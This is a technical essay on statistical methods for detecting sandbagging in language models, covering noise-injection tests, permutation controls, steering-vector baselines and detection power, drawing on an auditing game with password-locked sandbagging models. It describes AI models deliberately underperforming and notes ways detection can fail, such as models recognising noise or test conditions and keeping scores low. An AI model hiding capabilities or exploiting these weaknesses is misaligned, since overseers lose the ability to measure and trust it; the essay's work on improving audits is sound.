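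For a single copy chosen in advance, a 12-point lead has a p-value of about 0.35%. Bonferroni's correction multiplies this by 500. The result is above 1, so the corrected test provides no evidence. The permutation test gives a smaller p-value because it accounts for the baseline that all the leads share.

Shuffling answers within a column of the same table would be useless, because it changes which questions a copy got right but not how many, so the maximum never changes. Questions that refer to the same passage must move together. Shuffling each row separately also destroys the similarity between copies made from one noise vector at neighbouring strengths. The copies are then counted as independent, which makes the test too strict.

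Damaged copies cause more trouble for the shuffling test. Suppose strong noise makes half the copies get everything wrong and leaves the rest unaffected. Shuffling spreads their wrong answers over every column, and the best shuffled score falls to about 37. The best undamaged copy, at about 58, looks extraordinary even though the noise hasn't improved any copy. Using the best copy's lead over the unchanged model avoids this false alarm but makes the test too strict, because the shuffled leads average about 12 points and the real lead is only 8 or 9. A tester can leave out the noise strengths that ruin the model, but should identify them using other questions.

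The shuffle also fails if the unchanged model always gives its most likely answer. Its score then contains no sampling luck, so it is not exchangeable with the copies' scores. Suppose noise flips each answer with a 10% chance, whether it was right or wrong. The best of 500 copies would lead by 12 points only about 4% of the time, but the row shuffle would still give 24%. A tester who can describe the null model this precisely should simulate it directly.

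### Two checks on real models

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) used within-question shuffling to check a correction on four real benchmarks. They compared up to 15 models, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Their method sets one cut-off for all the comparisons, based on the largest difference that chance would produce. For the 210 comparisons on one benchmark, a difference had to exceed 3.51 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single planned comparison.

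They then shuffled the model labels within each question, so that no model was really better than another. They did this 200 times for each benchmark, and the method named at least one false winner in 5.0% to 7.0% of the shuffles, depending on the benchmark. The target was 5%, and the estimates have standard errors of 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points, so the correction worked about as intended.

This covers only luck from the questions. Li and Ni also compared each model with itself, using different wordings and orders of the answer options for the two sides. A version of the method that averaged over the two kinds of prompt produced a false winner 18.7% of the time, although its error rate was close to 5% in simulations with a shared set of prompts. A noise test that uses a different prompt for the altered copies than for the unchanged model could go wrong in the same way.

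In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) searched 1,089 locations inside the language model Mistral-7B to test whether it represents demographic groups in a way that reflects how differently those groups answer opinion surveys. At each location, Robbani correlated the distances between groups inside the model with the distances between their survey answers. Robbani ran a separate search for each of six pairs of attributes, such as age and political party.

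For the permutation test, Robbani shuffled the group labels in the survey data 2,000 times, recalculated the correlation at each of the 1,024 attention heads and kept the largest from each shuffle. The threshold that this largest correlation exceeded in 5% of shuffles was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the attributes. The largest correlations in the unshuffled data ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 and exceeded the 5% threshold for all six pairs. For four pairs the p-value was below 0.0005, the limit for 2,000 shuffles.

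The winning correlations passed the test, but they were still too high. When Robbani chose the heads on part of the data and measured them on the rest, the highest correlation fell from 0.74 to about 0.6, and the lowest from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32. For the weakest pair, race and religion, no head was chosen in more than 22 of 200 random splits. The test gives good evidence that some head carries the information, but not that the chosen head is the best one.

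In a second experiment, the corrected p-value depended heavily on the unit of shuffling. Robbani replaced one group's internal activity with another's, one layer at a time, and measured whether the model's answers moved towards the second group's. Each pair of attributes had 240 results, from 12 pairs of groups answering 20 questions each. When Robbani treated the 240 results as independent, the best layer for race and political ideology had a corrected p-value of 0.0005. Treating each pair of groups as one unit raised it to 0.066. The larger figure is correct, because answers from the same pair of groups share that pair's peculiarities. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* likewise advises that when one person's successive brain scans resemble each other, researchers can treat only whole people as exchangeable.

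### JANUS and its decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes JANUS, a test for finding where a language model's errors concentrate. The test starts with a list of yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as whether the text is long. For each property, it compares the error rate on questions that have it with the rate on those that don't.

JANUS divides the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. On the discovery set, it makes decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the questions. A decoy applies to as many questions as the original property but has no real connection with the errors. For any threshold, the test estimates the share of false findings as

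(*L*/*K*) × (decoys that pass) / (real properties that pass)

where *L* is the number of real properties and *K* the number of decoys. It uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is 10% or less. A property that passes must then show a difference of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on the holdout questions.

Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on 160 questions that asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a code in a set of linked tables. They had made some questions harder by requiring three lookups instead of one. The model got 65% of the harder questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties, five of them related to the longer lookups. Benjamini–Hochberg with *q* at 10% selected the same six, and a permutation test on the maximum selected three.

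Neither JANUS nor the standard methods found anything in samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. An ordinary search for groups with high error rates did produce candidates, including one LongBench v2 group with a 93% error rate.

In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, one property had a 36-point difference in the discovery questions, with a p-value of 0.8%. Correcting for the 34 properties tested raised the p-value to 28%. In the holdout questions, the difference was 5 points.

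#### False reports when nothing is there

Repantis and colleagues measured false alarms by shuffling the errors among the questions 50,000 times, so that no property had any real connection with the errors. The table shows how often each method reported at least one property, before and after the holdout check.

| Questions | Benjamini–Hochberg, before | Benjamini–Hochberg, after | JANUS, before | JANUS, after |
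|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

Both methods had a limit of 10%. The decoy rule exceeded it by far on LongBench v2, which had 41 properties and only 100 decoys. More decoys helped, as a second set of simulations showed:

| Decoys | Any false report before holdout | After holdout |
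|---|---|---|
| 41 | 40.4% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 22.6% | 8.4% |
| 200 | 14.1% | 5.2% |
| 500 | 12.5% | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.8% | 3.7% |

Ranking explains most of this pattern. With 100 decoys, each decoy that passes adds 0.41 to the expected number of false findings. That is too many when only one property passes, so a single property must beat every decoy. If no property has a real effect, the largest of 141 similar chance results belongs to one of the 41 properties with probability 41/141, or 29%. With 1,000 decoys, a property can pass with up to two decoys above it, and the same reasoning gives about 11%. The actual rates are somewhat lower, probably because many of the properties overlap and behave like fewer than 41. An estimate of zero false findings may therefore mean only that the tester made too few decoys.

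The holdout check removed less than two-thirds of the false reports on LongBench v2. It had only 60 questions. Even if a property split them evenly, the difference in error rates would have a standard error of about 13 points, so chance differences of 10 points are common.

#### What JANUS can detect

Repantis and colleagues also simulated audits in which one property really raised the error rate from a base of 40%. The table shows how often JANUS confirmed the effect.

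| Audit | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Difference needed for about 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

Finding nothing on the two benchmarks is therefore weak evidence against moderate differences. Larger samples would help, but a true difference below 10 points would still usually fail the holdout rule.

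I see little reason to prefer the decoy rule in a test for sandbagging. It raised more false alarms than Benjamini–Hochberg in all three settings, and Repantis and colleagues do not claim it is better. The holdout check is more useful, and it works with any search method.

### Confirmation on fresh items

The simplest correction is to retest the winner once on fresh items. The retest is a single planned comparison, so its ordinary p-value is valid regardless of how many trials the search included or how closely related they were. The retest controls the false alarm rate only for the claim that this altered model beats the unchanged one.

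The tester has to choose the winner, the cut-off and the number of fresh questions before asking any of them. Both models should answer the same fresh questions under the same conditions. The questions must also represent the task, and if they are not independent of each other, the p-value must allow for their grouping.

Retesting the winner on fresh questions can be more powerful than correcting the original scores. Suppose one of the auditor's 100 sentences raises accuracy from 50% to 60% and the others do nothing. A test on the best score, with a cut-off of 67 out of 100, detects that sentence only about 9% of the time, but the sentence gets the highest score about 32% of the time. If the auditor then gives the winner and the unchanged model 1,000 fresh questions each, a 5% test will almost always confirm the effect. This raises the auditor's power from 9% to about 32% with a fifth more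 answers. Using those extra answers to lengthen the original trials would raise it only to about 11%.

The method still fails whenever a lucky trial comes first, and the tester may then be tempted to keep searching. If each confirmation uses new questions and has a 5% false alarm rate, an honest model will fail at least one of five confirmations about 23% of the time, and at least one of ten about 40%. Each confirmation is valid alone, but reporting only the one the model failed inflates the false alarm rate again.

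A tester who plans at most *k* attempts can test each at α/*k*. Without a fixed limit, the first attempt can use α/2, the second α/4, the third α/8 and so on, since these levels never add up to more than α. With α at 5%, the seventh attempt would need a p-value below 0.04%. Both schemes need new questions for each attempt. Repantis and colleagues warn against using holdout errors to adjust the candidates or thresholds, because a question that helped reject one winner has then also helped choose the next.

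## What to compare with when no known-honest model exists

If a noised copy beats the original on fresh questions, the auditor still has to find out how much an honest model would have gained from the same treatment. The best way is to apply that treatment to an honest copy. But an auditor usually has only the suspect model, and every substitute for the honest copy relies on an assumption that may be false.

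### Prompts in the Institute's audit

In Taylor and colleagues' game, the searchers had one known-honest model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as a reference. The rules barred them from comparing suspects with each other or working out which public model the other team had started from. These restrictions imitated an outside audit of a single set of weights.

The reference model was a poor guide to how much a prompt should help an honest model, because it already scored 97% and had almost no room to improve. Maple, an honest model, won or drew only 5% of its tic-tac-toe games, but 48% with a transcript of a successful game in its prompt. The searchers took this as strong evidence of sandbagging. The jump was too large to be luck, since over 100 games it would be about 20 standard deviations. But the opponent was deterministic, so Maple could win by copying the moves in the transcript. The transcript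 also helped it use the game's tools correctly.

The public model behind Maple scored 4%, so a comparison with it would have shown that Maple had lost nothing. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that the average gain from prompts did not differ significantly between tasks where models were sandbagging and tasks where they weren't. But when they compared each model's gain with that of the model it came from, the sandbaggers generally gained more. That comparison requires the original weights, which an outside auditor would rarely have.

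The searchers made mistakes even with an exact control. In the first phase, they suspected Yew more than any other model, although it was the honest model and differed from the reference model only in its added idle layers. They suspected it because they expected a model with 73 billion parameters to do better than one with 8 billion. Cedar, a real sandbagger, had learned to imitate the same reference model. So when a suspect behaves like a weak honest model, the resemblance alone can't show whether it is weak or pretending.

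### Six substitutes

Each substitute is a different null model, so each can rule out a different innocent explanation. Like a permutation test, each also requires something to be exchangeable.

| Substitute | Explanation it can rule out | What has to be exchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated chance distribution | Luck in sampling answers | All answers, which must also be independent with a known success rate |
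| Reruns of the unchanged model with new random seeds | Luck on the actual questions, with the actual grader | Runs with and without the change |
| Tasks the model has no reason to fail | A change that helps on every task | Gains on the suspect task and on the control tasks |
| Earlier checkpoint or related model | A change that helps honest models of this kind | Gains of the suspect and of its relative |
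| Random directions of matched strength | Any push of this size | The chosen direction and the random ones |
| Shuffled labels | A direction that owes nothing to the labels | The two labels within each pair of examples |

#### Sampling luck

A calculated distribution requires no extra model runs, but it depends on the assumptions in the table. Reruns replace those assumptions with data, although judging a maximum with them takes a lot of computation. If noise makes no difference, a batch of 500 noised copies is as likely to contain the best score as any batch of 500 reruns, so the auditor needs at least 19 batches of reruns to reach a p-value of 5%. The auditor can reduce the computation by using perhaps 50 reruns to estimate how often the model answers each question correctly, and then simulating the batches.

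Reruns can be a misleading comparison when noise makes the answers more variable without making them better. If the model always gives its most likely answer, every rerun gets the same score, but the best of many noised copies can score higher by luck.

Rerunning tests did make the searchers more cautious in a practice round of the game. One prompt raised a model's score on hard science questions by 10 points, which was significant at the 5% level, but the gain did not appear consistently in reruns. The model was in fact sandbagging, so an unstable gain doesn't prove that a model is honest. Neither method would have cleared Maple, because its gain was real.

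#### Control tasks

An auditor who suspects a model of hiding knowledge about chemical weapons could apply the same noise while the model answers ordinary chemistry questions, then compare the gains. The gains are comparable only if the two sets of questions match in accuracy, format and difficulty. Accuracy matters because luck alone adds fewer points when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. The model may also sandbag on the control questions, as Cedar did on most of its tasks, and then the gains may not differ.

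Comparing performance across tasks helped in the practice round. One sandbagging model beat the reference model by about 30 points on hacking challenges but only matched it at writing code, the task it was sandbagging on.

The choice of control material can also create false alarms. The searchers used probes, which are simple classifiers for signs of deception in a model's internal state, and compared the scores with those on a small set of harmless conversations. Maple looked suspicious, but the effect disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger and more varied set. They say that control material should closely resemble the test, but that the closer it is, the harder it is to be sure the model behaves honestly on it.

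#### Earlier checkpoints and related models

Further training can reduce an honest model's ability. Maple and a second honest model, Baobab, each scored 11 points lower on the hacking challenges than the models they came from, which is why the game did not include those two pairings. An auditor who used the earlier models as the standard might have wrongly accused both.

Differences in running conditions can also distort the comparison. Yew computes exactly the same answers as the reference model, but it scored 68% at tic-tac-toe against the reference model's 97% because its extra layers made it so slow that many games hit the time limit. Using an earlier checkpoint for comparison has another problem, which is that it may already have begun sandbagging. Both models would then gain from the treatment, and the comparison would fail to flag the suspect model.

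### Models that can tell which condition they are in

A sandbagging model has to recognise the questions it fails on purpose, so it can probably tell them from control questions. It could then underperform on both sets, or behave differently in any condition that looks like a test. Either response breaks the exchangeability that the comparison depends on.

Some models can also detect the treatment. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed four models two sentences, added noise to the activations for one sentence and asked which one they had disturbed. With enough noise, all four models were right about 80% of the time or more, and two Qwen models were always right. To check that the noise did not just draw the models towards the disturbed sentence, the researchers asked easy questions about the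 sentences' topics. At moderate noise strengths, the models could locate the noise and still answer over 95% of these questions correctly, although for Llama-3.1-8B the range of strengths where this held was very narrow.

After one or two examples, the two larger Qwen models also learned to distinguish Gaussian noise from dropout, which sets random activations to zero. A model may therefore be able to tell apart two kinds of damage that a tester considers equivalent.

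These experiments differ from a noise-injection test. The models had an undisturbed sentence for comparison and were asked about it directly, whereas noise in the weights affects everything the model reads. The models also weren't trying to hide anything. Still, an auditor cannot rule out that a model can notice the noise and keep its score low.

### Random directions are not neutral

Random directions are useful controls when a tester has chosen a steering direction for a reason and wants to know whether an arbitrary one would have as large an effect. They add little to a noise-injection test, because its trials are already random perturbations.

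Steering a model in a random direction can have a large effect. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered a model's stories towards or away from events that change relationships between characters. At the second-highest strength, steering towards such events raised their share by 17 percentage points, and steering away lowered it by 24. A random direction of the same strength lowered it by 6.6 points. Steering away looks stronger when compared with no steering, but steering towards looks stronger, by 24 points to 18, when both are compared with the random direction. Jung and colleagues used only one random direction, so another might have given a different result.

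Random directions can also improve a model's performance if the tester searches for the best way to apply them. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, built vectors to help models answer questions in other languages after seeing examples in English. For each language, they tried 96 combinations of six layers, four strengths and four positions in the prompt, and chose the combination that scored best on validation questions. They ran the same search with random directions. The table shows accuracy on separate test questions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

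| Steering | School mathematics, 12 languages | Logical inference, 14 languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| Random directions | 62.4% | 63.4% |
| Language vectors | 65.9% | 64.3% |

Random directions achieved 29% of the language vectors' gain in mathematics and 68% in inference. Kirtane and Huang attribute this to the search, which can find settings that suit even an arbitrary direction. The 1.4-point gain in mathematics could be luck, since the scores imply only 84 test questions per language, but the inference test is about four times as long. A tester who compared the searched vector with only the unsteered model would credit the vector with all of the gain. The control has to go through the same search, as shuffled data must in a permutation test.

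Beating random directions is also a low standard. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) measured how well a vector built for one task could make a model perform it. In a Llama model, the vector's effect was 0.82, and four other directions of the same length had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the vector's effect was 0.54 and a random direction's was 0.18, but three other structured directions had effects between 0.61 and 0.67. If the random direction had been the only comparison, the Qwen vector would have looked specific to its task.

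### SteerCheck and matching by side effects

In *SteerCheck* (August 2026), Luo, Liang and Xuan compared one steering vector with three kinds of control. They built the vector to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. For each pair of examples with different answers, they subtracted the model's internal state for the unwanted answer from its state for the wanted one, then averaged the differences. They added this average at layer 28 while the model answered 128 test questions, and measured how far its preference moved towards the wanted answer.

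Testers usually match controls by length, but two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues instead matched them by their effect on unrelated output. They adjusted the strength of each direction until it changed the model's word probabilities on neutral prompts by about the same amount. They measured this change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more, and kept its average between 0.09 and 0.11. They never used the sycophancy scores to set the strength.

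Their reasoning is easiest to see for a small push of strength *c* in direction *v*. The divergence κ is approximately

κ ≈ ½ *c*² *v*ᵀ*Fv*

where *F* is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to a push in each direction. The change in the behaviour score *s* is about *c* × *v*ᵀ∇*s*, where ∇*s* is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Solving the first equation for *c* and substituting gives

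change in *s* ≈ √(2κ) × *v*ᵀ∇*s* / √(*v*ᵀ*Fv*)

With κ fixed, a direction has a large effect only if it moves the score a lot relative to how much it disturbs the output overall. Matching directions by length lets that disturbance vary.

#### Three families of controls

Luo and colleagues drew 320 directions from each of three families:

- Isotropic directions are equally likely to point any way in the model's internal space.
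- Subspace directions are random combinations of the eight directions in which the model's activations vary most.
- Sign-randomized directions come from the same pairs of examples as the real vector, but a coin toss decides which answer in each pair counts as the wanted one.

The real vector moved the score by 4.23. To pass, its average effect had to beat each family at the 1% level after Holm's correction. The table gives each control's cosine with the real vector, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

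| Family | Controls that matched or beat the vector | Corrected p-value | Result | Controls with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0 of 320 | 0.9% | Pass | 0% |
| Subspace | 0 of 320 | 0.9% | Pass | 8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4 of 320 | 1.6% | Fail | 25% |

A tester would have reported a specific effect using only isotropic directions, but not using only sign-randomized directions. The result failed narrowly and would have passed with two controls above the real vector instead of four, or with a 5% standard.

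The complete test had a second part, meant to catch vectors that improve the average while harming some answers. It compared the seventh-lowest of the 128 individual effects with the same figure for the controls. The vector failed this part against all three families, so the overall verdict was negative. Luo and colleagues had not measured how often this part would detect a real effect, so they treat the failure as a lack of proof.

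#### Shuffled labels that keep the signal

All four sign-randomized controls that beat the real vector pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, so randomizing the signs had not removed the signal from them.

This happens because of the rescaling. Suppose each pair's difference has a part that all the pairs share and a part that is peculiar to the pair. In the real average, the shared parts add up. With random signs they mostly cancel, but so do the peculiar parts, and by about the same factor. Setting the shuffled vector to the required strength then magnifies what remains of both. If *d*ᵢ is the difference for pair *i*, and *u* is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the real average, the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

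rms(*d*ᵢ · *u*) / rms(‖*d*ᵢ‖)

where rms is the root mean square over all pairs. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more examples does not help. The formula predicted 0.61 for the audited vector, and the measured value was 0.58. In 21 combinations of model, layer and example set, simulations gave values between 0.44 and 0.92.

Retained alignment does not invalidate the p-value. If the two labels in each pair are exchangeable, some shuffles should resemble the original, and the test allows for that. But retained alignment makes the control stricter than its name suggests, because the vector has to outperform near-copies of itself. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines next to the p-value, which requires no further model runs.

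Exchangeability can fail for ordinary reasons. In the examples used to build the vector, the wanted answer always began with "No" and the unwanted one with "Yes". A vector that only made the model say "No" could therefore beat shuffled labels even if it had nothing to do with sycophancy.

The isotropic controls had the opposite weakness. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular to any chosen vector, so they test very little of the space. They still produced 26% of the real vector's effect on average. Controls whose cosine with the vector was around 0.3 produced 73%, and those around 0.9 produced 97%. The vector clearly had more effect than a random direction, and reversing it moved the score by −3.90, but many moderately similar directions worked nearly as well. Luo and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the results, and it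 covers one behaviour at one layer of one model.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (November 2026) reached a more favourable result for steering. Across 109 settings, the real vectors had an average effect of 0.124, while controls matched by length, by shuffled labels and by side effects all averaged close to zero. However, individual controls can have strong effects even when their average is near zero, because random signs turn a vector backwards as often as forwards. Each comparison used only 20 controls, so no p-value could fall below 1/21, or 4.8%.

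#### Comparing opposite cases

Testing the reverse situation can reveal an alternative explanation that a comparison with random directions would miss. In a further experiment, Luo and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and another in which the user was right, and scored each model in two ways. Steering improved the scores when the user was wrong in all four combinations of model and scoring method, but in three of them it also lowered the scores when the user was right. The vector may have made the models contradict users in general instead of making them more truthful.

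### Positive controls

If a detector finds nothing, the auditor needs to know whether it could have found anything. A positive control is a case where the effect is known, or at least very likely, to be present. Without one, SteerCheck's negative verdict might only mean that the test is impossible to pass.

Luo and colleagues therefore ran the complete test on vectors that made models continue English text in French, an effect that should be easy to detect. As a harder comparison, they also tested vectors meant to reduce toxic language. Each test used 512 questions and 999 controls per family.

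| Model | French | Less toxic language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Pass | Fail |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Pass | Pass |

The test can therefore be passed, even with its strict second requirement. But none of the three passes remained a pass under a check that allowed for a slight departure from exchangeability. These tests also randomized the signs in a more balanced way, so the cosines from the first audit do not apply to them.

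A tester can also plant an effect of known size. Luo and colleagues built directions with a chosen cosine to ∇*s*, the direction in which the sycophancy score rises fastest. Under a looser rule, which compared average effects with the top 5% of 100 controls from each family, the test detected planted directions with a cosine of 0.20 but missed those with a cosine of 0.15. The missed directions moved the score by 3.94 (93% of the audited vector's effect). So a negative result from this test is weak evidence against even quite large effects.

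For sandbagging, a password-locked model can serve as a positive control, as Cedar and Oak did for the Institute's noise test. It shows that a detector can find that kind of sandbagging, but it cannot replace the missing honest baseline because it does not show how honest models respond.

### Fields with no signal-free data

Physicists who look for gravitational waves, ripples in space from events such as colliding black holes, have a similar problem. *A Search For Gravitational Waves from Perturbed Black Hole Ringdowns* (2009) points out that they cannot switch off the source to record pure noise. But a real wave reaches widely separated detectors almost simultaneously, so they can shift one detector's record by much longer than a signal lasts and search again, and any match is then an accident. *All-sky search for long-duration gravitational wave transients with LIGO* (2015) analyzed the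 shifted records in the same way as the unshifted ones. It obtained 38.7 years of background data from 100 shifts of one dataset.

The shifts have to preserve everything except the signal. Two detectors on the same site share disturbances, and shifting their records breaks that connection too, so the search underestimates how often noise produces a match. Real signals cause the opposite error, because a wave in one detector's record can match noise in another's. *Systematic errors in estimation of gravitational-wave candidate significance* (2016) explains that this makes the search too cautious. Wąs, Bizouard and colleagues (2009) showed in *On the background estimation by time slides* that more shifts help only up to a point, because the error in the estimated false alarm rate eventually stops shrinking.

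A noise test could borrow this method by scoring every noised copy on two separate sets of questions. The auditor would count the copies that beat the original on both sets, then pair each copy's score on one set with a different copy's score on the other and count again. A higher count for the true pairs would show that the copies differ in quality. They might differ only because noise ruined some of them, so the auditor would still have to retest the best copy against the original.

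Brain-imaging researchers can't scan an inactive brain, but they can check for false positives using scans of people at rest. In *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson used resting scans from 499 healthy people and analysed them as if the people had been doing tasks. The researchers invented the task timings, so any response to the tasks was a false positive. In about three million analyses with standard software, some methods that should have produced a false positive 5% of the time did so up to 70% of the time, while a permutation test generally stayed close to 5%.

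An auditor can do a similar check by labelling some runs of the unchanged model "noised" and putting them through the whole analysis. Any alarm is then false, so the check shows whether the analysis handles luck correctly. It cannot show how often real noise would improve an honest model. Eklund and colleagues could be sure that nobody in the scanner was following their invented tasks, but an auditor who relabels runs still doesn't know whether the model is honest.

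## How to report detection power without a baseline

A detector's power means little without its false alarm rate, because an auditor can raise both by lowering the cut-off. Papers on sandbagging tests seldom report both. They more often report an accuracy, a p-value for the difference between two groups, or how many noise vectors were enough to raise the score.

### Accuracy, p-values and five seeds

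Accuracy combines false alarms and missed sandbaggers, weighted by the mix of honest and sandbagging cases in the test. If one model in 20 is sandbagging, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time but has no power. Tice and colleagues' classifier was right 96.2% of the time, but on equal numbers of honest and sandbagging cases, a mix that an auditor is unlikely to meet.

A p-value for the difference between two averages shows only that the averages probably differ. It shrinks as researchers collect more data, even if the two groups overlap as much as before. A detector has to judge one model at a time, and data about other models does not make that model's score clearer.

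Tice and colleagues also write that "merely five instances" of noise are enough to improve sandbagging models. Each instance is one pass through all the noise strengths. In their calculation, a single pass on a sandbagging model beat the cut-off 82% of the time on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 61% to 100%. This is the closest they come to stating power. But the cut-off was the highest ratio from honest runs of the same model on the same benchmark, which an auditor without a baseline does not have. The cut-off's false alarm rate also depends on the number of honest runs. If all the runs are exchangeable, a new honest run has a one in six chance of beating the best of five earlier runs, and a one in 26 chance of beating the best of 25.

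Whether five passes are enough depends on how often one pass works. If passes succeed independently, five passes have at least a 90% chance of one or more successes only when each pass has at least a 37% chance. All the models in Tice and colleagues' calculation met that condition. If only one pass in 100 unlocks a model, five passes would succeed about 5% of the time.

Simpler audits can also need more than a few repeats. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands language models recommend, reports a calculated power of only 15% to 23% for large effects with five repeats per question. In one of its datasets, reaching 80% power took 15 to 25 repeats. These audits compare typical results rather than maxima, so the numbers do not apply to noise tests.

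### The minimum detectable effect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a test would catch with a stated power, usually 80%, at a stated false alarm rate. For a single planned comparison with roughly normal errors, it is

(*z*(1 − *a*) + *z*(power)) × standard error

where *a* is the false alarm rate and *z*(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. For 5% false alarms and 80% power, the bracket is 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.5. If an auditor retests the winning copy and the unchanged model on 1,000 fresh questions each, and both score near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 points and the minimum detectable effect is 5.6 points. With 100 questions each, it is 17.6 points.

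Asking each question several times improves detection power only up to a point. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one answer per question to ten lowered the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. Those two figures imply that even unlimited repetition would leave a minimum of about 6.6%, because repetition averages out randomness in the answers but not in the choice of questions.

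Keeping the best of many trials raises the minimum detectable effect. On a 100-question test of a model that normally scores 50, a single planned trial has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 13 points. When the auditor keeps the best of 100 trials, the cut-off rises to 67, and a change must add about 20 points to reach it 80% of the time. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of hidden biases in language models, shows how to publish such limits. It gives the minimum detectable effect for several sample sizes and significance levels, next to confidence intervals for the biases it found, which ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

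### When extra trials stop helping

Suppose a fraction *q* of random changes disrupts the hiding. As with false alarms, the chance that *N* independent trials include at least one such hit is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

If a fraction *q* of changes are hits, it takes about 2.3/*q* trials to have a 90% chance of finding at least one. That is 22 trials if one change in ten works and 2,300 if one in 1,000 does. More trials also raise the cut-off, but slowly. The next table assumes that 1% of changes are hits, that the others do nothing, and that each trial uses 100 fresh questions. The cut-off keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole audit at 5%, assuming scores are normally distributed. The last three columns give the power when a hit adds 30, 15 or 5 points.

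| Trials | Cut-off | At least one hit | 30 points | 15 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.2 | 1% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| 10 | 62.8 | 10% | 14% | 11% | 6% |
| 100 | 66.4 | 63% | 65% | 36% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 69.4 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 86% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 72.1 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 8% |

For large effects, power almost exactly matches the chance of a hit, and adding trials raises power much more than the higher cut-off lowers it. For a 5-point effect, adding trials barely helps. Ten thousand trials will include about 100 hits, but hardly any will reach 72.

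The table lets the number of answers grow with the number of trials. An auditor with a fixed budget has to ask fewer questions per trial, and then there is a best number of trials. With 10,000 answers and hits that add 30 points, exact binomial calculations give the following:

| Trials | Questions per trial | At least one hit | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 13% |
| 50 | 200 | 39% | 42% |
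| 100 | 100 | 63% | 65% |
| 200 | 50 | 87% | 81% |
| 400 | 25 | 98% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 10 | nearly 100% | none |

Power peaks at around 200 trials. With 1,000 trials of ten questions each, luck produces a perfect score so often that no cut-off can keep false alarms below 5%.

However large the budget is, noise may never unlock some sandbagging models, such as those whose lock alters the whole internal state. If 40% of sandbaggers are like that, power cannot rise much above 60%, and no experiment on the other 60% will reveal this limit.

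The other limit is that noise really does improve some honest models. If a fraction *r* of changes improves an honest model enough to raise an alarm, the same formula with *r* in place of *q* gives the chance of finding one, and no correction for luck removes it. If *q* is 1% and *r* is 0.1%, the gap between the two probabilities is widest at about 255 trials, where the search finds a hit in 92% of sandbaggers and a misleading improvement in 23% of honest models. At 1,000 trials the figures are nearly 100% and 63%, so the last 745 trials mostly add false alarms. An auditor who does not know *r* cannot tell how many trials make the gap widest.

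### The Institute's noise test

The AI Security Institute's average improvement ratios, 1.094 ± 0.116 on sandbagged tasks and 1.038 ± 0.076 on the others (p = 0.018), allow a rough estimate of power. Taylor and colleagues do not say whether the figures after the ± are standard deviations or standard errors, but they are almost certainly standard deviations. If they were standard errors, the difference of 0.056 would have a standard error of 0.139, and an ordinary unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.7, not 0.018.

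A two-sided p-value of 0.018 would then require about 34 results in each group. Across the two models, only about six model-task pairs involved sandbagging, so the researchers probably counted several noise seeds for each pair.

If the ratios are roughly normal, the cut-off that gives 5% false alarms is 1.038 + 1.645 × 0.076, or about 1.16. That is 0.59 standard deviations above the sandbagging average, so about 28% of sandbagged tasks would exceed it. The table shows the same calculation for other false alarm rates, along with the share of alarms that would be correct if one task in 20 were sandbagged.

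| False alarm rate | Cut-off | Power | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.21 | 15% | 44% |
| 5% | 1.16 | 28% | 23% |
| 10% | 1.14 | 36% | 16% |
| 20% | 1.10 | 47% | 11% |

At the 5% cut-off, more than three-quarters of the alarms would be false. The absence of an alarm would be even less informative, lowering the probability of sandbagging only from 5% to about 4%. If the researchers had collected ten times as many results with the same averages and spreads, the p-value would have fallen far below one in a billion, but the power would still be 28%.

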